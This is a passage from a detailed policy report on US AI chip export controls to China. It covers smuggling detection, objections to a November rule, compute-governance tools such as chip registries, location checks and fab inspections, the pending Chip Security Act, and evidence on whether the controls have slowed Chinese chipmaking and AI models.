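| Banned chips sell in China for little more than elsewhere | Demand is weak, or similar chips are legally available |
| Several new cloud accounts share payment details and run at the same times | They belong to departments of one company |

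Power is especially useful to check because it is hard to fake. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws around 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. If a company has bought that many but has only two megawatts available, most of the chips must be in storage or somewhere else.

Taking a product apart gives the strongest evidence of a leak, but that evidence usually comes last. By the time TechInsights found the TSMC die, Huawei already had many others. A large order from an unknown designer is weaker evidence, but a foundry can see it months before the first wafer is finished. BIS can therefore gain more by having foundries investigate doubtful orders than by waiting for proof, although these investigations also delay orders from innocent companies.

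### Objections from industry and partner countries

The November rule quickly affected products that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rule threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, some made with processes about ten years old. BIS replies that a foundry can't rely on what a customer says about a chip's performance, and Sophgo's order is a good example.

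The objection is still convincing for the oldest nodes. Nvidia's 2017 V100, which TSMC made with an improved version of its 16 nm process, had nearly the largest die a lithography machine can print but only 21 billion transistors. One die at 16 nm can't come close to the 30 billion limit, although a package with several dies could. BIS could therefore probably exempt single-die chips at these nodes with little risk.

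South Korean companies worry about losing orders too. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung, and small designers without BIS approval were the main users of the packagers' route. A Singapore designer with no Chinese owners now has to get approval or a licence before Samsung can deliver its chips. BIS would answer that shell companies look exactly like such designers. That is a fair reason to check them, but BIS needs to decide quickly and may not have the staff to do so.

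Data centre operators object that the rule is unclear and partly retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", and advises companies to comment on the limit and on which data centres count as linked. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The operators have a good case on past rentals, because BIS's published advice had said that such services were outside its rules. Their case for continuing the rentals is weaker, because a rented H100 can train a model as well as one installed in Shanghai.

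Privacy is another concern. To find a customer who has split its work across many accounts, a cloud company may have to compare the timing, payments and identities of all its users, including law-abiding researchers and start-ups. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted replied that a well-chosen limit would affect only large, expensive clusters. That is true of the 12 million TPP limit itself, but much less true of a search for small accounts working together.

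The five newly listed countries resent the exemption for American companies, under which Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. Washington's best defence is that it can inspect and punish companies based in the United States much more easily than foreign ones. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November, when he said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised heavy penalties without giving details.

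Beijing has called the rule "economic coercion". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that China has exploited such loopholes for years. Closing one may lead Chinese companies to use the others more. Tang and Tran expect that companies unable to rent chips abroad would try harder to buy them, legally or through smugglers. Washington has made legal purchases easier by allowing H200 sales to China. But Tang and Tran warn that officials will find it very hard to check who uses those chips in China, whereas Malaysia might at least let inspectors into a data centre there.

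## Using the concentration of chipmaking to govern AI

Export controls use the narrow supply chain for chips to hold back particular countries and companies. Some researchers want governments to use that supply chain more broadly, for instance to prevent anyone from secretly training an AI model that many countries would consider too dangerous. They call this approach compute governance, which means controlling or monitoring computing hardware to influence who can build and run advanced AI.

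### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI developers need data, algorithms and chips, but data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why chips are easier to govern. A large training run uses too much electricity to hide easily, a seller can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count the chips and work out how much computing they can do.

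Very few companies make AI chips, even compared with nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related good that the main supplier countries control. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that made chips below 14 nm in 2023.

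Comparing AI chips to uranium makes the chips look easier to govern than they are. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds an undeclared stock has good reason for alarm. An undeclared AI chip is weaker grounds for alarm because it may be running an ordinary commercial service, such as product recommendations.

Some laws already depend on measuring computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but officials rely on the developers' own figures. An agreement between rival countries would need much better evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a body that would follow every AI chip from the fab through packaging and sale to installation. Any plant that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop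 making AI chips, and the agreement's council could cap total annual production.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and three include inspections of fabs. Some of the proposals share authors, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems. Several come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

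### Who could stop production, and who would have to agree

An advanced fab needs all of its essential inputs, but only one willing supplier of each. To stop production, governments must therefore cut off every good supplier of at least one input. The table shows the smallest groups of governments that could do this outside China. The timings are rough.

| Input | Governments that could cut it off | When output would suffer |
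|---|---|---|
| Advanced dies and CoWoS packaging | Taiwan, for most of the world's supply | At once |
| EUV machines, parts and service | The Netherlands; also Germany (mirrors and lasers) or the United States (light sources) | Within weeks or months |
| Advanced photoresists | Japan, almost alone | Within weeks to a few months |
| HBM | South Korea and the United States together | When stocks ran out |
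| Etching and deposition machines, parts and service | The United States and Japan together | Within months to years |

Each of these governments can block advanced chip production or deny chips to others, but none can run, improve and direct the fabs alone, because each needs companies in the other countries. They would have to maintain a coalition to use their control for anything more than stopping production.

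The vetoes are unequal because the United States can put pressure on TSMC and ASML through its rules on foreign products, while Taiwan and the Netherlands have much less influence over American companies. Using a veto also harms the country that uses it. If the Netherlands stopped servicing EUV machines everywhere, it would badly damage ASML, its most valuable company, and encourage others to replace it. How many governments have to agree depends on what they want to achieve.

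**Denying chips to one state** requires the cooperation of every government whose companies could supply a good substitute. For EUV machines, a Dutch refusal has been enough. For HBM, South Korea and the United States both have to refuse. For servicing DUV machines, the Netherlands and Japan matter most, and neither has fully joined the American restrictions. Countries through which smugglers can ship chips can also undermine the policy, though to a lesser extent. The target's consent isn't needed, but it can retaliate, as China did by restricting rare earth exports.

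Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could count most new AI chips, because their companies make the dies and the memory. China would have to agree to count the rest, most importantly Huawei's output, which has less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

But 4% is a lot of computing power. If a developer could link all the processors Huawei is expected to make in 2026 and run them at 40% of their top speed, it could repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4 in about 17 days. Nobody is likely to link them all, but a much smaller share could do the same work in a few months. A count that left out China would help catch smugglers, but it would not reassure anyone who feared a secret Chinese project.

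Taiwan could halt most advanced chip production in a day by closing TSMC's fabs. But Samsung, Intel and SMIC would continue producing chips and have a strong incentive to expand. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China would therefore all need to agree to a lasting worldwide pause. If China refused, the Netherlands and Japan could withhold parts and service from SMIC, but its DUV lines might keep running for years.

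*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine production quotas, a chip registry and limits built into the hardware. The paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

The distribution of know-how across countries would help keep such an agreement in place. If a government broke a pause by taking over the fabs on its territory, foreign suppliers could cut it off, as they could an invader. But a state that already had a complete supply chain would lose little by leaving the agreement.

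Using the vetoes to deny chips to China makes the other two aims harder to achieve. It gives China reason to build its own supply chain and to suspect that foreign officials counting its chips are looking for what to restrict next. Washington would probably have to offer China something in return for taking part in a count, most obviously access to better chips.

### Which tools work today

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each is to use. The table shows some of the ratings:

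| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Export controls, physical inspections, analysis of trade data, monitoring of fab construction |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registry, location checks by software, full control of what fabs produce |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, tamper-resistant location checks |
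| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; limits on links between chips, built into the chips |

The ratings are based on published work, so chip companies may be further ahead in private. Still, the ratings show a serious gap between the tools that work today, which mostly rely on visits, paperwork and cooperative companies, and the tools rivals would most want, which would work without trust.

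**A chip registry** would give each AI chip a unique identity and record its owner and location until someone destroyed it. Registering chips is simple, but checking that a fab has registered them all is harder. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with 65 dies the size of an H100. If 44% of the dies work but the fab reports 40%, it can hide about 52,000 good dies a month. Counting wafers would not reveal them, so inspectors would need the test results for each die. Inspectors could also compare the number of processors with deliveries of HBM, since hidden dies would need memory too.

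**Location verification** relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge that only that chip's secret key can answer, and measures how long the reply takes:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years.

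The main weakness is that someone could extract the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who did so could fake the chip's location, for instance by responding from another device in Singapore. A chip that is disconnected from the internet doesn't respond, so officials would have to treat a missing response as suspicious or require chips to stop working unless they regularly passed a location check.

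**Limits built into chips** could go further. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block has a computing allowance that runs down with use, and it shuts off its part of the chip unless a regulator renews the allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add protection against attacks that read a key from the chip's power use.

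Ansari argues that such protection doesn't have to be perfect. A well-equipped government laboratory could open one chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. The greater danger is a weakness that someone adds during design or manufacturing, because every copy would have it.

Ansari cites an estimate that these limits would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in early 2027, the limits would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. By then Chinese DUV machines may be printing 7 nm chips at commercial scale, and nobody could make a wholly Chinese supply chain adopt the limits without Beijing's consent.

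**Fab inspections** could start much sooner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that inspectors check that a fab makes only approved designs and no more chips than the agreement allows. Satellite images and electricity records could confirm that a fab had shut down.

TSMC would have good reason to object to foreign inspectors, because much of its know-how is visible to people who spend time in its fabs. An agreement could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping inspectors out of the production area. They could count the wafers entering and leaving the fab, look at test results and watch the packaging plants. They would learn little about how TSMC achieves its yields, but they would have to trust that no wafers left by another route.

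### Where the American bills stand

The Chip Security Act would bring one of these tools into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0, according to Legis1. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to help officials find out whether someone had diverted a chip.

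That version doesn't require location signals. Periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements by the company would also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Depending on what the Commerce Department chose, the act could create a worldwide system of location checks or only add paperwork.

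The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But Foster's account is plausible, because the H100 already has much of the security hardware that location checks need.

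The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports, because they would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. Nvidia would find the checks more attractive, but only if officials relaxed other restrictions in return.

The Chip Security Act is now in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the proposed ban on Blackwell sales. On 8 December 2026, Congress was on track to pass all three, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the lawmakers' support to new criticism of Huang from both parties.

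The Chip Security Act would do little to help count the world's chips, because the committee's version covers only chips sent to or moved within other countries, and most AI chips are in American data centres. China would be unlikely to accept inspections under an agreement that left out the chips in America.

### Limits and possible replies

**Many chips are already installed.** Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and nearly 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. But it had located the data centres of only 15% of all the chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records could find many more. But satellites become unreliable for data centres below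 about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Supporters of a registry can reply that old chips matter less each year. Nvidia now adds so much computing power annually that a registry started in 2027 might cover most of the world's total within a few years. A pause in production would remove this advantage, because unregistered chips would keep their share.

**Developers need less computing power each year for the same result.** *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. 10,000 would be enough after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. The developer could then use a site that satellites might miss.

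Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this works for the largest models.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that tracking each new chip from the fab still works when fewer chips are enough to be dangerous. But finding hidden chips becomes impossible, which is a good argument for starting a registry early. An agreement that required monitoring every cluster of a few hundred chips would also be far more expensive and intrusive than one that covered a few large sites. Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict some AI research, and accepts that control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

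**New suppliers may appear.** China is building its own chip supply chain, and Japan's government is funding a new chipmaker, Rapidus, that aims to produce 2 nm chips. Ansari also cites a mathematical model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation.

New suppliers would weaken a policy of denial much more than a system for counting chips. A single new seller of EUV machines would end the Dutch veto. But if the number of advanced fabs grew from 20 to 30, inspectors could still visit all of them if the host governments agreed. As China's independence in chipmaking becomes more realistic, the case grows for an agreement that includes China over one that depends on cutting it off.

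**The system gives a few states great power over everyone else.** All the governments with a veto over the leading supply chain are wealthy, and most are American allies. Countries that only buy chips have no veto. If Washington could remotely switch off chips in Brazilian or Indian data centres, it could do so in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Ansari warns that large AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors, and that an authoritarian government could abuse its control over who gets computing power.

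Some researchers propose that a chip should shut down only if several governments approve. This would prevent one government from acting alone, but nobody has designed such a system in detail, and the governments would first have to agree on who gets a vote. Registries and inspections raise a milder form of the same concern, because they let a government see where chips are but not turn them off. That makes them a better place to start, and they are also closer to working.

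### Keeping the supply chain narrow or spreading it

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should deliberately keep the supply chain concentrated. They may one day decide that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and they will be able to act on that decision only if they can still find and monitor the chips. That may no longer be possible if many countries make advanced chips by then. Barnett classifies losing the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse.

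Nobody can say in advance when too many chips or fabs will have spread, so Barnett wants governments to act before there is clear evidence that time is running out. Barnett recommends using export controls to stop more countries from acquiring chipmaking machines, or at least to allow exports only to places that would probably accept inspections later. Barnett also wants to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

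Barnett thinks the downsides of these steps are fairly small. That is more plausible for a registry than for the concentration of chipmaking, which has large downsides. A blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chip production even if no fab were attacked. Spreading plants across more countries would reduce this danger and leave buyers less exposed to pressure from any one government.

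War would also endanger Barnett's plan. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that a direct conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible. If dependence on Taiwan made a war more likely, or drew the United States into one, the concentration of chipmaking would threaten the agreement it was supposed to make possible. It is unclear whether this dependence raises the risk of a war between the two countries, because it may also help to deter an attack.

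Much of this disagreement disappears if governments spread the factories without spreading independent control of the technology. TSMC's plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany protect buyers against a disaster in Taiwan. Yet they belong to one company with one set of records and still need ASML's machines, so inspectors would have only a few more sites to visit. The plants also meet Barnett's minimum condition if the host countries would accept inspections. A new chipmaker with its own technology in a country that refused inspectors would weaken compute governance much more.

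For an agreement that depends on several governments being able to stop each other, it would be better if no country had the whole chipmaking supply chain. The United States is the difficult case because it already has much of the chain. If enough of the remaining suppliers followed TSMC there, the country would be much safer from a blockade of Taiwan, but it would also need its partners' consent less. American officials who worry about a blockade have little reason to accept that part of the chain should stay abroad.

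## Judging whether the controls have worked

If Washington offered China better chips in return for joining an agreement on AI, it would give up whatever its export controls have achieved. People disagree about what the controls have achieved, partly because they judge them against different aims. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials say they want to hold back China's ability to make advanced chips, limit its access to AI computing and keep the United States ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI and only incidentally about chips. On that view, a good new Chinese etching machine matters only if it eventually gives Chinese AI companies more computing power.

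| Aim | Measure | Recent figure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Chinese chipmaking | Transistor density of SMIC's best process | Half that of TSMC's 3 nm process for Nvidia's newest chips | SMIC with EUV machines and full foreign support |
| Limit Chinese AI computing power | China's share of the world total | About 10% | China's share if it could buy freely |
| Slow Chinese AI models | Time behind the best American models | Seven months on average since 2023 | The lag if Chinese developers had all the chips they wanted |
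| Protect American industry | Sales and research spending | $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia sales to China in one quarter of 2026 | Sales if Washington allowed everything and only Beijing set limits |

Nobody can observe the situations in the last column, so every verdict on the controls relies on an estimate of what would have happened without them.

### Slower chipmakers and busier toolmakers

SMIC's history provides a rough before-and-after comparison. It went from 28 nm to 7 nm between 2017 and 2022, but four years later its best process is only about a quarter denser than TSMC's original 7 nm process. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips is twice as dense as SMIC's best, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead through 2030.

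The lack of EUV machines is the most likely reason for this slowdown. But the Dutch government was already withholding them from SMIC in 2019, three years before the main American rules. SMIC's slowdown is therefore good evidence that this one narrow control worked, but much weaker evidence that the later rules did.

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly over the same period, especially in etching and deposition. Critics say the controls caused much of this growth. That is plausible, because a ban on foreign machines removes the competition that once left SMEE with almost no customers.

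But Beijing wanted the same result long before the controls. Its 2014 chip policy aimed for a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service also say that looser American rules before 2018 let American companies help build China's chip industry. China would therefore have kept advancing without the controls, probably with more foreign help and less urgency. The controls seem to have affected Chinese fabs' choice of suppliers more than Beijing's goals.

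A control can help China's toolmakers and hurt its chipmakers at the same time. A fab that has to buy a worse Chinese machine makes fewer working chips, but the purchase gives the toolmaker revenue and experience. This may be a good tradeoff for the United States to someone who thinks the next five years of AI development matter most, but it looks worse to someone more concerned about 2040. China is still far from independent. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

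### How far behind China is in computing power

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that share had fallen over time.

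Smuggling explains part of the difference, because the 5% leaves out smuggled chips. That 5% is roughly a million H100s' worth of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of another 660,000 by the end of 2025, which would raise China's share to about 8%. The two figures also differ because one counts chips by location and the other by owner. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so these companies can use more computing power than either figure suggests.

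The gap is large on any of these counts, but the controls may not have caused all of it. American companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2023, which would have reduced China's share even with free trade. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, tried to isolate the effect of policy in 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Blackwell that Nvidia proposed for China, the ratio would fall below four.

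This illustrates how much chip sales could matter, but the lower ratio depends on China buying B30As in very large numbers. Beijing's response to a different Nvidia chip in 2026 makes that doubtful.

Chinese developers have often said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes the same caution elsewhere in the industry.

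Companies that want Beijing's permission to import chips have a reason to exaggerate their shortage, but their purchases are consistent with their claims. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and people rarely pay smugglers for something they can easily get at home. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

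Chinese chips may still be useful for training despite that preference. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can train large models on domestic chips when they have to, though they probably need more chips, electricity and engineers' time.

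### How far behind Chinese models are

The best evidence that the controls have failed is how good Chinese models are. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" and puts the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

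These percentages are hard to interpret because, when the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a difference of 3% can represent a large difference in ability. A lag in months is easier to relate to the aim of slowing China down. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. On the same index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

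Even a lag in months depends on the method. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January and a new one scores 150 in July. In December, a Chinese model scores 146. There are at least three ways to measure its lag:

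- It is 11 months behind the January model, the last one it beats.
- It is five months behind the July model, which still beats it.
- If American ability rose steadily between the two releases, it reached 146 in mid-to-late April, so the lag is a little over seven months.

scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores, which is closest to the third method. An analyst who wanted to show that the controls had worked could choose the first, and an opponent could choose the second.

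A lag of seven months is short, but not absurdly so, given that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Barnett cites rates at which computing needs fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if Chinese developers knew the same methods as American ones and had a seventh of the chips, they would match an American model after six months to nearly two years. This check is rough, because national totals don't show how many chips a developer uses to train one model. But it means that a seven-month lag is compatible both with controls that work and with controls that do nothing.

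We also can't compare the lag before and after the controls began, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023. A lag in test scores also misses part of a chip shortage's effect, because companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Low prices and free downloads account for some of that difference, so the revenue gap is also an imperfect measure of the shortage's effect.

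### What the controls cost American companies

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so a control that cuts sales could eventually weaken the lead it is supposed to protect. Long (2025) estimates this effect in *Decoupling Risks*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants to keep the controls to a minimum. The main estimate is for a full decoupling, in which American companies sell no chips to China, not for the present rules.

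China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, or $77 billion. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development. The model assumes that this share would stay the same:

$77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion

That is about 24% of the industry's research spending. ITIF also modelled milder cases:

| Scenario | Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost sales in the first year | Lost research spending |
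|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| Half | 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| Quarter | 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| Bans on listed companies only | 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion |

The current rules are much closer to the bottom of this table than the top because American companies can still sell most ordinary chips to China.

Some of the assumptions probably make the losses too high. In the model, foreign competitors take over all the lost sales, which Washington could partly prevent with the foreign direct product rule. Every lost Chinese sale also counts as lost revenue, although TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked and Nvidia can often sell the same production capacity to someone else. On the other hand, Long points out that companies usually cut the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls, so keeping that share constant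 is cautious. The model also covers chips but not chipmaking machines, and losing the Chinese market would be much more serious for Lam Research and Applied Materials, which have earned around a third of their revenue there, than for Nvidia.

Beijing can also block these sales. In 2023, it banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to China. A fair estimate of the cost of American controls must exclude sales that Beijing would have blocked anyway.

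### Why the cause is hard to identify

The controls have never been stable enough to evaluate as a single policy, and the policy on the H20 alone changed twice in 2025. Chips also keep working for years, so a model that a Chinese company releases today may depend heavily on chips the company bought under older rules. DeepSeek's success with V3, which it trained on H800s, is therefore better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rules than of what a complete ban would do.

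Antitrust terms that Beijing set for Nvidia in 2020 also helped buyers stockpile. The Congressional Research Service reports that they require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. And if smugglers really supplied a third of China's computing power, part of the rules' apparent failure was poor enforcement. Washington could respond to that by hiring more inspectors, whereas it should drop the rules if they can't work.

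Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by training their models on the outputs of American ones. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. AI researchers call this distillation, and companies often do it with their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

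Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official's view is convenient for Washington, because it would mean that the chip controls were working and something else was undoing their effect. But the Chinese side also has an interest in crediting its own engineers.

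Zhipu's progress probably came partly from its own methods, not only from distillation. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, its GLM-5.2 model reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents in mid-2026, and a model that only imitates others would have trouble overtaking them.

The next year may provide better evidence, because American companies are trying to stop distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, and names both the export controls and the crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it. American developers are also installing much more powerful chips, which could widen the gap even if neither the controls nor the crackdown had any effect.

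### The H200 as a test of two theories

The dispute over Nvidia's H200 comes closest to an experiment. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and the January 2026 rule set the conditions. Supporters and opponents of the sales both expected Chinese companies to want the chip, but they disagreed about the effects.

Supporters thought sales would keep China dependent, because Chinese developers would go on writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei would lose the customers and income it needs to improve its own. Opponents thought sales would relieve China's worst shortage without hurting Huawei. The Institute for Progress argued that Huawei would still sell every chip it made, because it can't make enough to meet demand, and predicted that Beijing would protect Huawei's market by restricting imports of American chips. A critic quoted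 in Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* added that every chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies.

The quantities involved were large. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) accompanies the licence records, which show how far the requests, approvals and deliveries differed:

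| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers' requests for American licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| American approvals in the same period, including AMD's MI325X | 879,000 |
| Purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that Beijing reportedly approved in January | More than 400,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| H200s that reached several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

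The approved chips alone had at least as much computing power as all the AI processors Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The 3.4 million chips requested would have had nearly four times as much. That total may include duplicate or inflated requests, since the chips would have cost $85 billion to $102 billion at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists some of the approvals: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the chips approved. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China, but the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according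 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Few of the chips arrived, because Beijing held them back. The January approvals, described in a news report on LexisNexis that cited unnamed sources, did not lead to quick deliveries. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to TrendForce. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. The companies had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

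Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why it had stopped. At the same assumed prices, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales or the press estimate is too high.

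The theory that sales keep China dependent has held up badly, because it needed Beijing to let Chinese companies rely on Nvidia, and Beijing refused. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had already fallen below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware, and the brokerage Bernstein projects about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei (Park, 2026, *The Great Decoupling*). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Supporters could fairly reply that Beijing restricted the H200 precisely because it feared that sales would hurt Huawei, but a policy that works only with Beijing's cooperation is still of little use against it.

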